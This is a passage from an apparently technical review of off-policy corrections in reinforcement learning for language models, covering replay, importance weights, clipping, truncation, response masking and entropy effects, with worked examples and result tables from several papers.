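A system can also pause unfinished responses, update the model and then let the responses continue, as DeepSeek's does. Slow responses then reach a later batch instead of being dropped, but older versions of the model have written part of them. This is usually better than dropping them, because the trainer can use the logged token probabilities to weight old responses but not missing ones.

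The correct denominator depends on how the response became old.

| Source of the age | Probability in the denominator |
|---|---|
| The sampler is one update behind | The token's probability under the previous version |
| The trainer makes several updates from one batch | The token's probability under the version that sampled the batch, for every one of those updates |
| The weights change partway through a response | Each token's probability under the version that drew it |

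Yang and colleagues keep the lag at exactly one update by pausing generation while they send out new weights. In other systems, several kinds of lag add up. If the trainer makes four updates per batch and the samplers are one batch behind, the responses are between four and seven updates old when the trainer uses them.

Suppose version 1 of a model sampled the first token of a two-token response with probability 0.2, and version 2 sampled the second with probability 0.5. If the current model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the token ratios are 1.5 and 1.2, and the whole-response ratio is their product, 1.8. If the trainer instead used version 2's probabilities for both denominators, and version 2 gave the first token a probability of 0.3, the first ratio would be 1 and the trainer would not correct for that token's age.

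Recomputing the denominator later can be impossible even if all the old weights were saved. Solar's system recomputes its KV cache, the saved results for the text so far, whenever it loads new weights. DeepSeek's system keeps the old cache to save time, so it generates the next tokens by applying new weights to results from old ones. Running either set of weights over the text would not reproduce the probability logged at sampling time, which is still the right denominator.

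The limits that Solar and DeepSeek set on token staleness also filter by length. Suppose the model's weights change every 2,000 tokens, a token stays fresh for four updates, and at least half of a response must be fresh. The loss then excludes the first 4,000 tokens of a 12,000-token response, and the trainer drops every response longer than 16,000 tokens. The dropped responses have an inclusion probability of zero, so reweighting can't restore them. The tokens excluded from the 12,000-token response include the opening, where the model often chooses its approach, so the update assigns no credit or blame to that choice.

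### Replay

Prioritised replay draws some stored responses more often than others. If stored response i has priority p_i, its chance of being drawn is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

where α sets how strongly the priorities matter. The trainer chose these probabilities, so it knows them exactly. By the Hansen–Hurwitz rule, a weight of 1/(N·P(i)), where N is the number of stored responses, makes the average update the same as if the trainer had drawn from the store uniformly. To estimate the current policy's gradient, the trainer must also multiply by the importance ratio, because older policies wrote the stored responses.

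*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* samples responses in proportion to |advantage|^α, with α = 0.5. This is informative selection, since the advantage depends on the reward. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. Replay draws the success 2.65 times as often as any one failure, so it makes up 27% of the draws from that group instead of 12.5%. This raises the average advantage from zero in the original group to +0.45 in the draws. For a group with one failure, the average in the draws is −0.45.

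If the stored responses still followed the current policy, this imbalance would only change how much each prompt counts, because successes and failures push the model in the same direction on average. With older responses, the imbalance also causes drift. The rule for constants in the advantage implies that replayed responses to hard prompts pull the model towards the old policy, while those to easy prompts push it away.

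The stored advantages also become outdated. If the model now solves the prompt 60% of the time, a new success would have an advantage of about 0.8, but the stored success still has an advantage of 2.65.

The paper acknowledges these biases but leaves out the weight 1/(N·P(i)), on the grounds that it would cancel the emphasis on large advantages. The weight would cancel that emphasis in the average update, but as in the factory survey, weighted replay could still reduce noise without changing what the update estimates on average. The paper compares its method with uniform replay but not with weighted replay.

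Its results are positive but modest. The method kept all the new responses, added half as many old ones, and discarded responses more than ten steps old. Over three runs per setting, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks changed as follows.

| Model | GRPO | With prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2% ± 0.2 | 11.8% ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9% ± 0.1 | 16.5% ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% ± 1.0 | 29.4% ± 2.3 |

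The gain on the largest model could easily be chance, given the spread between runs, and a single run on an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. Replay also trains on more tokens per step. When the 4B runs had trained on equal numbers of tokens, replay scored 0.75 points higher on the four contest benchmarks.

Single runs on the 1.7B model tested prioritisation and the age limit separately. Uniform replay scored 16.2% and advantage-prioritised replay scored 16.6%. Raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 lowered the score to 15.3%, while GRPO without replay scored 15.8%.

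Compared with GRPO, replay also made correct responses 23% to 34% longer relative to wrong ones. The paper suggests this is because replay reinforces rare successes on hard prompts, which tend to be long responses, and suppresses rare failures on easy prompts. It didn't test these two effects separately.

Old responses do more harm when they replace new ones. Two simpler methods in the same paper, which drew each batch from a single pool of new and old responses, scored 0.8 and 1.8 points below GRPO on the 4B model. Tian and colleagues also found that reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses slowed learning on Qwen3-4B and lowered its final performance.

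### Priorities that fade with age

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* introduces FreshPER, which lowers a response's priority gradually instead of setting an age limit:

p_i = (|r_i| + ε) · exp(−age/τ)

Here r is the reward, ε is a small constant, age is the number of updates since sampling, and τ is usually 500. The experiments used α = 0.6. Because priority depends on reward, failures that earn 0 have a priority of only ε, and replay consists mostly of successes. Failures have a high priority only if the task gives them negative rewards.

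FreshPER can weight each response by (1/(N·P(i)))^β, with β = 0.4 in its experiments. This only partly corrects for the selection, as a response's average influence remains proportional to p^(α(1 − β)), or p^0.36. Setting β = 1 would remove the bias from prioritising by reward, but it would also cancel the age factor's effect on the average update, because old responses would be sampled less often but weighted more heavily. A trainer could avoid this by correcting for the reward term alone.

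The table gives the highest score each method reached during training. Ordinary prioritised replay uses the same reward term without the age factor.

| Task | No replay | Ordinary prioritised replay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban puzzles, simple | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake navigation, from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
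| Geometry, from images | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

Ordinary replay did worse than no replay on every task in the table, so letting the priority fade clearly helped. The comparison between FreshPER and no replay is harder to interpret, because FreshPER makes two further updates for each round of new responses. Peak scores also don't show any later decline. On a text version of FrozenLake, adding the weights raised the peak only from 0.266 to 0.281, but the weighted run was the only one that ended at its peak.

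The best rate of fading depended on the task. On the simple Sokoban puzzles, the peak was 2.30 with τ = 500 and 1.50 with τ = 1,000, and training failed completely with τ = 1,500. On text FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 was best and τ = 1,500 was almost as good.

### Measuring the bias

In *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far replay moves the gradient estimate on control tasks, which benchmark scores don't show. At each iteration, they collected a large batch from the current policy and used its gradient as a reference. They then estimated the gradient repeatedly from replayed data, which let them separate the bias of these estimates from their variance.

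The method reuses data from an old policy only if the variance of the weighted gradient is at most c times that of a gradient from new data. With a store of 50 old policies and a strict limit of c = 1.01, little data qualified, so the bias was low but the variance was high and irregular. With stores of 200 or 800 policies and looser limits, the variance was low but bias made up most of the total error. Someone who monitors only gradient variance would choose the larger stores and looser limits, even where they give a larger total error.

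The bias remains despite importance weights because, like single-token ratios, they correct for the action taken but not for the situation in which it was taken. Zheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the bias that grows with the age of the data. The bound shrinks to zero over training if the learning rate falls and the store of past data doesn't grow too fast, but not if the learning rate is constant.

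These experiments used small policies on tasks such as balancing a pole, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to language models. But a team training a language model could use the same method of measurement, occasionally generating a large batch from the current model and comparing that batch's gradient with the one from replay.

### Are the weights necessary?

Some researchers argue that old responses don't need importance weights at all. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives the unweighted update without assuming anything about where the responses came from. It uses the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with the model at the start of the step, π_old, as the reference. Since every response has the same penalised reward at the optimum, any two responses to a prompt satisfy

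r_i − r_j = β · (ℓ_i − ℓ_j), where ℓ = log(π/π_old)

This equation holds for every pair, whichever policy generated the responses, so a trainer can fit the model by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. At the start of the step every ℓ is zero, and the gradient is proportional to the sum over pairs in the previous section. That sum is GRPO's update without importance weights or division by the standard deviation.

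The derivation justifies the squared loss for any data that covers the relevant responses, but the usual update takes only the first step towards its minimum. If the trainer then replaces π_old with the new model and takes another first step, it never reaches the minimum, so the distribution of the data matters again.

Suppose a trainer uses the same large store of old responses for many small updates. Response A is the best but makes up only 5% of the store. The table compares the policies that three update rules eventually produce, with noise averaged out.

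| Response | Reward | Share of the store | Exact weights | No weights, average reward as baseline | No weights, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
| B | 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| C | 0 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward | – | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With the average reward as the baseline, the push on A's logit is 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.028 and the push on B's is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. B gets the larger push because the old policy produced it ten times as often. Both unweighted updates improve greatly on the old policy, but they favour a good response that was common over a better one that was rare. New samples would weaken this effect because the updated model would change which responses enter the store.

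Another defence of unweighted updates is that they are pessimistic, meaning that they underestimate the benefit of moving away from the data. For any importance ratio w, w ≥ 1 + log w. If rewards are never negative, it follows that

average reward of π = E[w · r] ≥ E[r] + E[r · log w], with responses drawn from μ

The gradient of the right-hand side is E[r·∇log π], which is the unweighted update without a baseline, so this update raises a lower bound on the true average reward. In the table, it ends with each response's probability proportional to its share of the store times its reward. The policy can't move far from the data, which makes the update safe but also stops the policy from concentrating on A.

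The argument fails for negative advantages, which reverse the inequality. Making a failed response less likely then appears to bring unlimited benefit, because log w has no lower bound. Without weights, the update keeps pushing down the probability of a failed response at full strength even after it has become 1,000 times less likely, whereas exact weights would multiply that response's effect by 0.001.

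A lower baseline restores some of the pessimism, because it makes more advantages positive and so pulls the model towards the behaviour policy. This fits the result by Cao, Yuan and Xie that, with a shifted baseline, the data only needs to cover the policy used for comparison, which is a typical guarantee for pessimistic methods. But if the data is very old, the model is pulled back towards a very old policy.

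*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight equal to its whole-response ratio, capped at 1. This stops the update from pushing down failures that have already become much less likely. It also makes the balance between successes and failures depend on response length. Under the earlier normal model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the average weight of a failure is 0.43 at 1,000 tokens and 0.11 at 4,000, so training on long, old responses comes close to training on successes alone.

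*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) tests how much a model can learn from very old responses. Without the usual limits on the ratio, training on old data went better than with clipping for a while, then collapsed. The data was still informative, but the updates became unstable. The paper's method, M2PO, calculates the average squared log-ratio over a batch and leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios until that average falls below a limit. With responses at least 256 updates old, it matched on-policy training on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

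M2PO still uses importance ratios, so this result supports using old data more than it supports dropping the weights. In the earlier cooled-sampler experiments, unweighted runs collapsed at a refresh interval that was safe with weights. The case for unweighted methods is strongest when the responses are recent and most ratios are close to 1. But in the replay experiment with a 60-step age limit, accuracy had already dropped even though fewer than 1% of the replayed ratios fell outside the clipping range. Token ratios close to 1 therefore don't show that omitting the weights is harmless.

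The number of updates since a response was generated is a poor guide to whether it is still safe to train on. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on a mixture-of-experts model in which ordinary GRPO and GSPO collapsed at a staleness of 8, far below the 256 updates that M2PO tolerated. Learning rate, model architecture and the size of each update all affect how quickly the policy changes. A trainer can measure that change from the log-ratios and use it to set an age limit, but it should also check which response lengths and tasks the limit removes.

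## How much do clipping and truncation correct?

Most methods for training on old or mismatched responses limit the importance ratio in one of three ways. Clipping stops a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. Truncation keeps every sample but caps its weight. Masking removes a token or a whole response from the loss.

GRPO takes its clipping rule from PPO. For a token with ratio w and advantage A, the objective is the smaller of w·A and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A. If A is positive and w is above 1 + ε, or if A is negative and w is below 1 − ε, the clipped term is smaller. It is a constant, so the gradient is zero. Otherwise, the gradient is w·A·∇log π.

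The table shows the number that multiplies A·∇log π under each tool.

| Token's ratio | Advantage | Exact weight | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | Truncation at 2 | Masking outside 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Positive | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Negative | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Positive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Negative | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The second row is the dangerous one because clipping doesn't limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and a negative advantage is multiplied by 900. Li and colleagues identify this gap in their paper on trust region masking. The weight in the third row is below 1, so it can't make a gradient explode, although they describe that row as unbounded too.

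If the denominator of the importance ratio comes from the trainer's frozen copy of the model, every ratio is exactly 1 on the first step, so clipping does nothing, however much the sampler differed from that copy. On later steps, clipping limits how far the model moves from the frozen copy. It never corrects for filtering or cancellation.

### What a cap removes

Any weight can be split into the part below a cap c and the excess above it, written (w − c)₊, which is zero when w is below c. Since min(w, c) = w − (w − c)₊, the average of a capped estimate is

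E_μ[min(w, c) · f] = E_π[f] − E_μ[(w − c)₊ · f]

The last term, −E_μ[(w − c)₊ · f], is the bias. Truncated importance sampling limits the variance but introduces this bias. On August 5, 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed the method for the mismatch between sampling and training software, and five training libraries had adopted it by August 22.

On the earlier toy prompt, the sampler used a temperature of 0.5, and the four responses had weights of 0.73, 1.22, 2.43 and 7.3. A cap of 2 lowers the weights of C, which is wrong, and D, the rare correct answer. D now contributes 0.007 × 2 = 0.014 to the estimated success rate instead of 0.05, which lowers the estimate from 0.35 to 0.31. The table also shows the average push on D's logit, with the weighted average reward as the baseline.

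| Treatment | Weight on D | Estimated success | Push on D's logit | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 100% |
| Exact weights | 7.3 | 0.35 | 0.033 | 68% |
| Weights capped at 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.009 | 87% |
| Responses with weights above 2 masked | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 88% |

Capped weights correct more than half of the error in the success rate but restore only about a seventh of the missing push on D. In general, capping weakens the correction for responses that are rare under the sampler but not under the target policy, which are the responses that most need it.

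The verl library can also divide the capped weights by their average over the batch. This raises the toy estimate to 0.33 and restores the overall size of the update, but D still has 1.5% of the total weight instead of 5%. Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole responses. His guide describes capped whole-response weights as unbiased, which is true only if no weight reaches the cap.

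### Three policies and two ratios

Clipping and truncation can work together if each has its own ratio. Decoupled PPO, which Li traces to a 2021 paper by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, uses the three policies introduced earlier: the sampler μ, the frozen copy π_old, which serves as an anchor, and the learner π. The objective for each token is

min(π_old/μ, c) · min[ r · A , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ], with r = π/π_old

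The capped ratio π_old/μ corrects for the difference between the sampler and the anchor. Clipping applies only to the ratio r, which measures only how the policy has changed since the anchor.

Suppose a token has probability 0.20 under the sampler, 0.30 under the anchor and 0.33 under the learner. The correction weight is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, which is below a cap of 2, and r is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. The token's gradient therefore has a weight of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, which equals π/μ. A trainer that ignored the sampler's probability would use 1.1.

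Computing the anchor's probabilities takes an extra pass through the model. verl's bypass mode avoids this by using the sampler as the anchor. The clipping range is then centred on the sampler, and clipping can remove gradients even on the first step.

Clipping can work badly when the sampler and learner use different temperatures, as in the toy prompt. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, it removes the gradients of both correct responses, B and D, because their ratios are above 1.2 and their advantages are positive. It also removes the gradient of A, a wrong answer with a ratio of 0.73. Only C keeps its gradient, at 2.43 times its normal size. The update makes C less likely, but neither correct response contributes to it directly.

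Li and colleagues compared clipping with unclipped single-token weights on Qwen3-8B-Base, using different software for sampling and training. The clipped run had a larger gap between the two programs' probabilities and scored lower on competition mathematics.

### Where should a token cap fall?

As the log-odds formula showed, differences between sampling and training software change the ratios of unlikely tokens most. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the sampler tends to have overestimated the probabilities of the unlikely tokens that reach the trainer, because an overestimate makes a token more likely to be drawn.

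In a test on Qwen3-14B-Base with one update per batch, the gap between the sampling and training programs stayed large under truncated token weights, and scores were poor. The gap remained stable when both programs instead pruned every token with less than about two millionths of the top token's probability. Pruning combined with masking reached a peak score 26.55% above that of the uncorrected run. Like matched top-p sampling, pruning slightly changes the objective and leaves the excluded tokens out of it.

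*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* keeps the whole vocabulary and changes the cap. A fixed cap of 2 treats a ratio of 1.9 as acceptable for every token. But for a token at 99%, a ratio of 1.9 means that the programs' odds for that token differ by a factor of 91, while at 10% they differ by a factor of 2. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), the calibrated truncation mentioned earlier, therefore limits the difference in odds, which gives the cap

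1 + λ(1 − π), with λ = 2.3

where π is the trainer's probability for the token. The cap is 3.07 for a token at 10%, 2.15 at 50% and 1.02 at 99%. Below a probability of 56.5%, CIS allows larger weights than a fixed cap of 2, so it removes less from the tokens that most need reweighting. For very confident tokens, CIS replaces 1 − π with a minimum of 0.005, because the cap would otherwise act on rounding errors.

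The paper's tests on three mixture-of-experts models, mentioned earlier, also covered masks and whole-response corrections. IcePop masks tokens whose ratios fall outside a fixed interval, and KPop masks tokens on which the two programs diverge too much. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three seeds.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
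| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token weights capped at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| KPop | 33.5% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
| Capped whole-response weights | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Masked whole responses | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS scored highest on all three models, but its lead over the runner-up was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds was often about half a point. On every model, the fixed cap scored less than a point higher than no correction.

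Tests on the smallest model give stronger evidence that the position of the cap matters. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as CIS (4.3% compared with 3.8%), but average accuracy fell to 8.9%. Another test kept the CIS cap and also raised very small weights to at least (1 + π)/2, which reduced accuracy to 6.0%. Small weights reduce the influence of tokens to which the sampler gave too much probability. Raising these weights brings back the distorted gradients but barely reduces the variance, because nearly all the variance comes from ratios above 1.

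### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

CISPO applies truncation to the trainer's own updates. It multiplies the gradient of log π by min(w, 1 + ε), which it treats as a constant. If a token has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5, PPO clipping at 1.2 gives it no gradient, while CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2. If the advantage is negative, PPO uses the full 1.5 and CISPO still uses 1.2.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules with a new one, selective importance sampling (SIS), on Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

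| Rule for the token weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| No weights | 47.3% |
| Single-token ratio without a limit | 48.1% |
| GRPO clipping | 49.1% |
| DAPO clipping, with a higher upper bound | 51.2% |
| GSPO | 52.4% |
| CISPO | 54.4% |
| SIS, no clipping | 51.8% |
| SIS with GRPO clipping | 52.6% |
| SIS with DAPO clipping | 55.1% |

CISPO scored 3.2 points higher than DAPO, which suggests that the gradients that clipping removes are useful. But CISPO also limits the large weights on negative advantages, which may explain some of the difference.

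SIS is based on rejection sampling, a method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. At each position, let M be the largest ratio π/μ of any token in the vocabulary, and let w be the ratio of the sampled token. Rejection sampling accepts the sampled token with probability w/M and discards it otherwise, so the accepted tokens follow π exactly. SIS gives accepted tokens a weight of 1 and keeps rejected tokens with their ordinary weight w.

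The paper argues that this introduces no bias, since accepted tokens are already on-policy. But the rejected tokens no longer follow μ, so w is the wrong weight for them. Averaged over acceptance and rejection, a token's weight is

(w/M) · 1 + (1 − w/M) · w = w · [1 + (1 − w)/M]

The token that the sampler underrepresents most, the one with the largest ratio, gets no correction, because w = M and its average weight is exactly 1. On the toy prompt, SIS would always accept D and give it a weight of 1 instead of 7.3, and the estimated success rate would be 0.30.

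The paper's error bound has a related flaw. It shrinks as more weights are set to 1, so it would be zero if every weight were set to 1, even with a very old sampler.

SIS may still work well because it reduces variance by pulling large weights towards 1. It raised the average score by 1.1 to 6.4 points in all six mathematics comparisons and by 0.6 to 3.1 points in all six search comparisons. The gain persisted when the trainer made 16 updates from one batch. On a mixture-of-experts model, DAPO collapsed without SIS. Adding either SIS or routing replay reduced the instability, and combining them worked best. In practice, SIS calculates M from the sampler's ten most likely tokens, which adds about 1% to the time per step.

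### Caps and masks on whole responses

Whole-response ratios vary more as responses get longer, so any limit on them affects long responses more than short ones. The earlier normal model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, illustrates this for responses drawn from the sampler.

| Response length | Total weight left by a cap of 2 | Kept if the ratio is between 0.5 and 2 | Kept if the geometric mean is between 0.999 and 1.001 |
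|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 97% | 82% | 15% |
| 1,000 tokens | 58% | 25% | 36% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16% | 5% | 37% |

With a cap of 2, 100-token responses keep nearly all their influence, while 4,000-token responses keep about a sixth. The mask on the full ratio removes more influence. Most of the long responses it removes have ratios below 0.5. Dropping the lower limit would keep them, but they would contribute little because their weights are small.

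The last column is for a mask that Li recommends for long responses, which uses the geometric mean of the token ratios so that the same threshold can be used for every length. Averaging removes the growth with length, but short responses now fail more often than long ones because their averages fluctuate more. A trainer still needs to check how many responses of each length the mask removes.

GSPO also clips on this geometric mean. Its weights are nearly all close to 1, so clipping mainly determines whether the whole response keeps its gradient. GSPO beat GRPO by 3.4 points in the SIS comparison, but in the CIS comparison the smallest model was no better after GSPO training than before.

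*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* uses tempered weights, which are whole-response ratios raised to a power α, instead of a hard cap. Once divided by the group's average, these weights correct toward an intermediate policy proportional to π^α · μ^(1 − α). On the toy prompt with α = 0.5, this policy is the model sampled at temperature 2/3, and it succeeds 30% of the time. D makes up 1.9% of its responses, compared with 5% under the target policy and 0.7% under the sampler.

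The paper tested TETPO with samplers 32 updates behind the learner. GEPO, one of the alternatives, divides the learner's probability for each response by an estimate of the group's average probability. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
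| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

TETPO leads by at least two points, which is several times the standard deviation between seeds. M2PO peaked early and then declined, although it had previously succeeded with much older responses.

TETPO never sets a weight to zero, but it still applies PPO clipping to the tempered weights. If a successful response has a weight of 2.2 after tempering, clipping at 1.2 removes its gradient. Clipping can therefore discard a successful response that has become much more likely under the learner, which is the kind of response that importance weights are meant to strengthen.

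### Which mismatch should a mask measure?

Li and colleagues' trust region masking (TRM) removes any response in which the divergence at even one token exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the same for every length, so longer responses are more likely to be removed. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it, the mask keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses and 67% of 4,000-token ones. Li and colleagues also propose a variant that reduces this bias against long responses.

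On Qwen3-8B-Base, training collapsed with ordinary clipping. It stayed stable with either a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence at any token or a limit of 0.001 on the average divergence. When the researchers doubled both limits, neither kept training stable alone, but the two together did. A single extreme token and a steady accumulation of small differences therefore seem to be separate problems.

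Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that the geometric mean can hide large differences in both directions. Token ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1, although each token's probability has changed tenfold. Their method, cancellation-aware response masking (CARM), averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, so opposite changes don't cancel. If the exponential of that average is limited to 1.02, at most 8.9% of the tokens in a kept response can have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.28.

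This cancellation is correct for a whole-response weight, since a response with token ratios of 10 and 0.1 is equally likely under both policies. But GRPO applies a separate ratio to each token, and those ratios don't cancel in its loss. CARM is therefore better understood as a limit on large token-level errors than as a more accurate importance weight.

On one batch of 1,024 responses, both masks kept the same 160 and removed the same 668. The geometric-mean mask alone kept another 195, and CARM alone kept one. During training, however, each mask removed slightly more than half of all responses. The next table compares them with other masks. The mathematics columns show averages over four benchmarks, and the code column is for Qwen3.5-9B.

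| Mask | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| IcePop | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| TRM | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

Removing more than half of the responses improved the scores substantially, so the gradients from badly mismatched responses must have done more harm than good in these runs. The share removed doesn't explain CARM's lead over the geometric mean, since the two methods' shares differed by less than half a percentage point on the larger model. TRM also removed more responses than CARM but scored lower.

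In mathematics, IcePop scored lower than training without a mask, even though it came second on two of the three models in the CIS comparison. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the model, the software and how much of the mismatch comes from old weights. Li and colleagues recommend that a mask accept more than 70% of responses, which they treat as a sign that the policies are close enough for their theory to apply. CARM improved training while accepting fewer than half, though without support from that theory.

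However, masking also filters samples. If the mask mostly removes long or unusual successes, the update stops reinforcing them, and the reason won't be visible in the training reward.

### Should a mask remove only failures?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* masks a response only if its advantage is negative and the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold, which means the current policy π is less likely to produce it than the sampler μ was. DeepSeek argues that a model benefits most from learning from its own mistakes, but that mistakes far from its current policy can mislead it. It reports that the mask stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs, but gives no figures.

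Zhang and colleagues tested masking only failures on Qwen3.5-9B. With CARM's score and threshold, masking both successes and failures reached 75.63% on three years of the AIME mathematics competition, while masking only failures reached 60.28%. On a coding benchmark, the scores were 50.58% and 42.22%, respectively. In the paper's main comparison, the AIME average without any mask was 70.42%, so masking only failures seems to have been worse than using no mask.

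A likely reason is that removing only failures unbalances the advantages. Suppose a group has four correct responses with an advantage of +0.5 each and four failures with −0.5 each. If the mask removes two of the failures, the remaining advantages add up to +1 instead of zero. By the rule for constants in the advantage, this pulls the model back towards the sampler's older policy. A mask that removes successes and failures equally often doesn't have this effect.

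But the experiment didn't test DeepSeek's rule. CARM's score also removes failures that have become more likely, which are the most important ones to train against. DeepSeek's rule removes only failures that have become less likely on average. PPO clipping already does this for individual tokens by stopping their gradient, so DeepSeek's rule extends clipping to whole responses. The result is good evidence against combining a two-sided score with a one-sided mask, but weaker evidence against DeepSeek's version. A fair comparison would require DeepSeek's own score, with a threshold chosen for it.

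### Which tool reaches which departure?

The table shows how well these tools correct each departure described in earlier sections. "Corrected" means the average update would be right if no weight reached the cap. For long responses many weights do reach it, so the correction can be small in practice. "Limited" means the tool reduces the harm but leaves a bias even without a cap, and "untouched" means it doesn't address the problem. Single-token weights are never better than "limited" because they don't account for the prefix. The clipping column assumes that the trainer's frozen copy is the anchor. If the sampler is the anchor instead, clipping is also affected by differences in temperature, software and old model weights, but it may remove the wrong gradients.

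| Departure | Clipping | Capped token weights | Capped whole-response weights | Masks on extreme ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler at a different temperature, recorded correctly | Untouched | Limited | Corrected | Limited |
| Different sampling and training software | Untouched | Limited | Corrected | Limited |
| Older weights, including a change partway through a response | Untouched | Limited | Corrected | Limited |
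| Several updates from one batch | Limited | Limited | Corrected | Limited |
| Tokens excluded by top-p or top-k | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Probabilities recorded from the wrong distribution | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Prompts or responses filtered by reward or length | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Slow responses cancelled | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
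| Stored responses replayed by priority | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

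## Does clipping favour what the model already prefers?

Besides leaving most departures uncorrected, clipping adds a bias of its own. It stops unlikely tokens sooner than likely ones, which changes how varied the model's choices are. Entropy, the measure used earlier for the effects of temperature, puts a number on that variety:

H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a), summed over the possible next tokens a

For a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Researchers average entropy over the positions in sampled responses. In many runs this average falls quickly early in training, a pattern called entropy collapse. The responses in a group then become nearly identical, so more groups have zero variance in reward.

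### Why unlikely tokens reach the bounds first

*DAPO* (2025) illustrates the asymmetry with an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability. A rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the bound never limits it or any other token that starts above about 0.83. In the paper's experiments, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

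The limit applies to each batch separately, because each batch starts from a new frozen copy of the model. Even so, a token whose probability rose by the full 20% with every batch would need 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, and it would have to appear in all of them.

Unlikely tokens also reach the lower bound first. A small change in a token's logit changes its log-probability by (1 − π) times as much, so the same logit change moves the ratio about ten times as far for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.9. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted clipping events early in GRPO training and found that most involved low-probability tokens.

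The effect on entropy depends on which updates clipping removes. If the logit of a token with probability π rises by a small amount Δ, the entropy H changes by −π·(log π + H)·Δ. Making a token more likely lowers entropy if its probability is above exp(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.70. Hao and colleagues sort updates into four cases on this basis.

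| Update | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Penalised | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The upper bound lowers entropy because it mostly removes rewards for unlikely tokens, while the lower bound raises entropy because it mostly removes penalties on them. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) supports this with measurements showing that updates stopped at the upper bound would typically have raised entropy, and those stopped at the lower bound would typically have lowered it.

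### Training on random rewards

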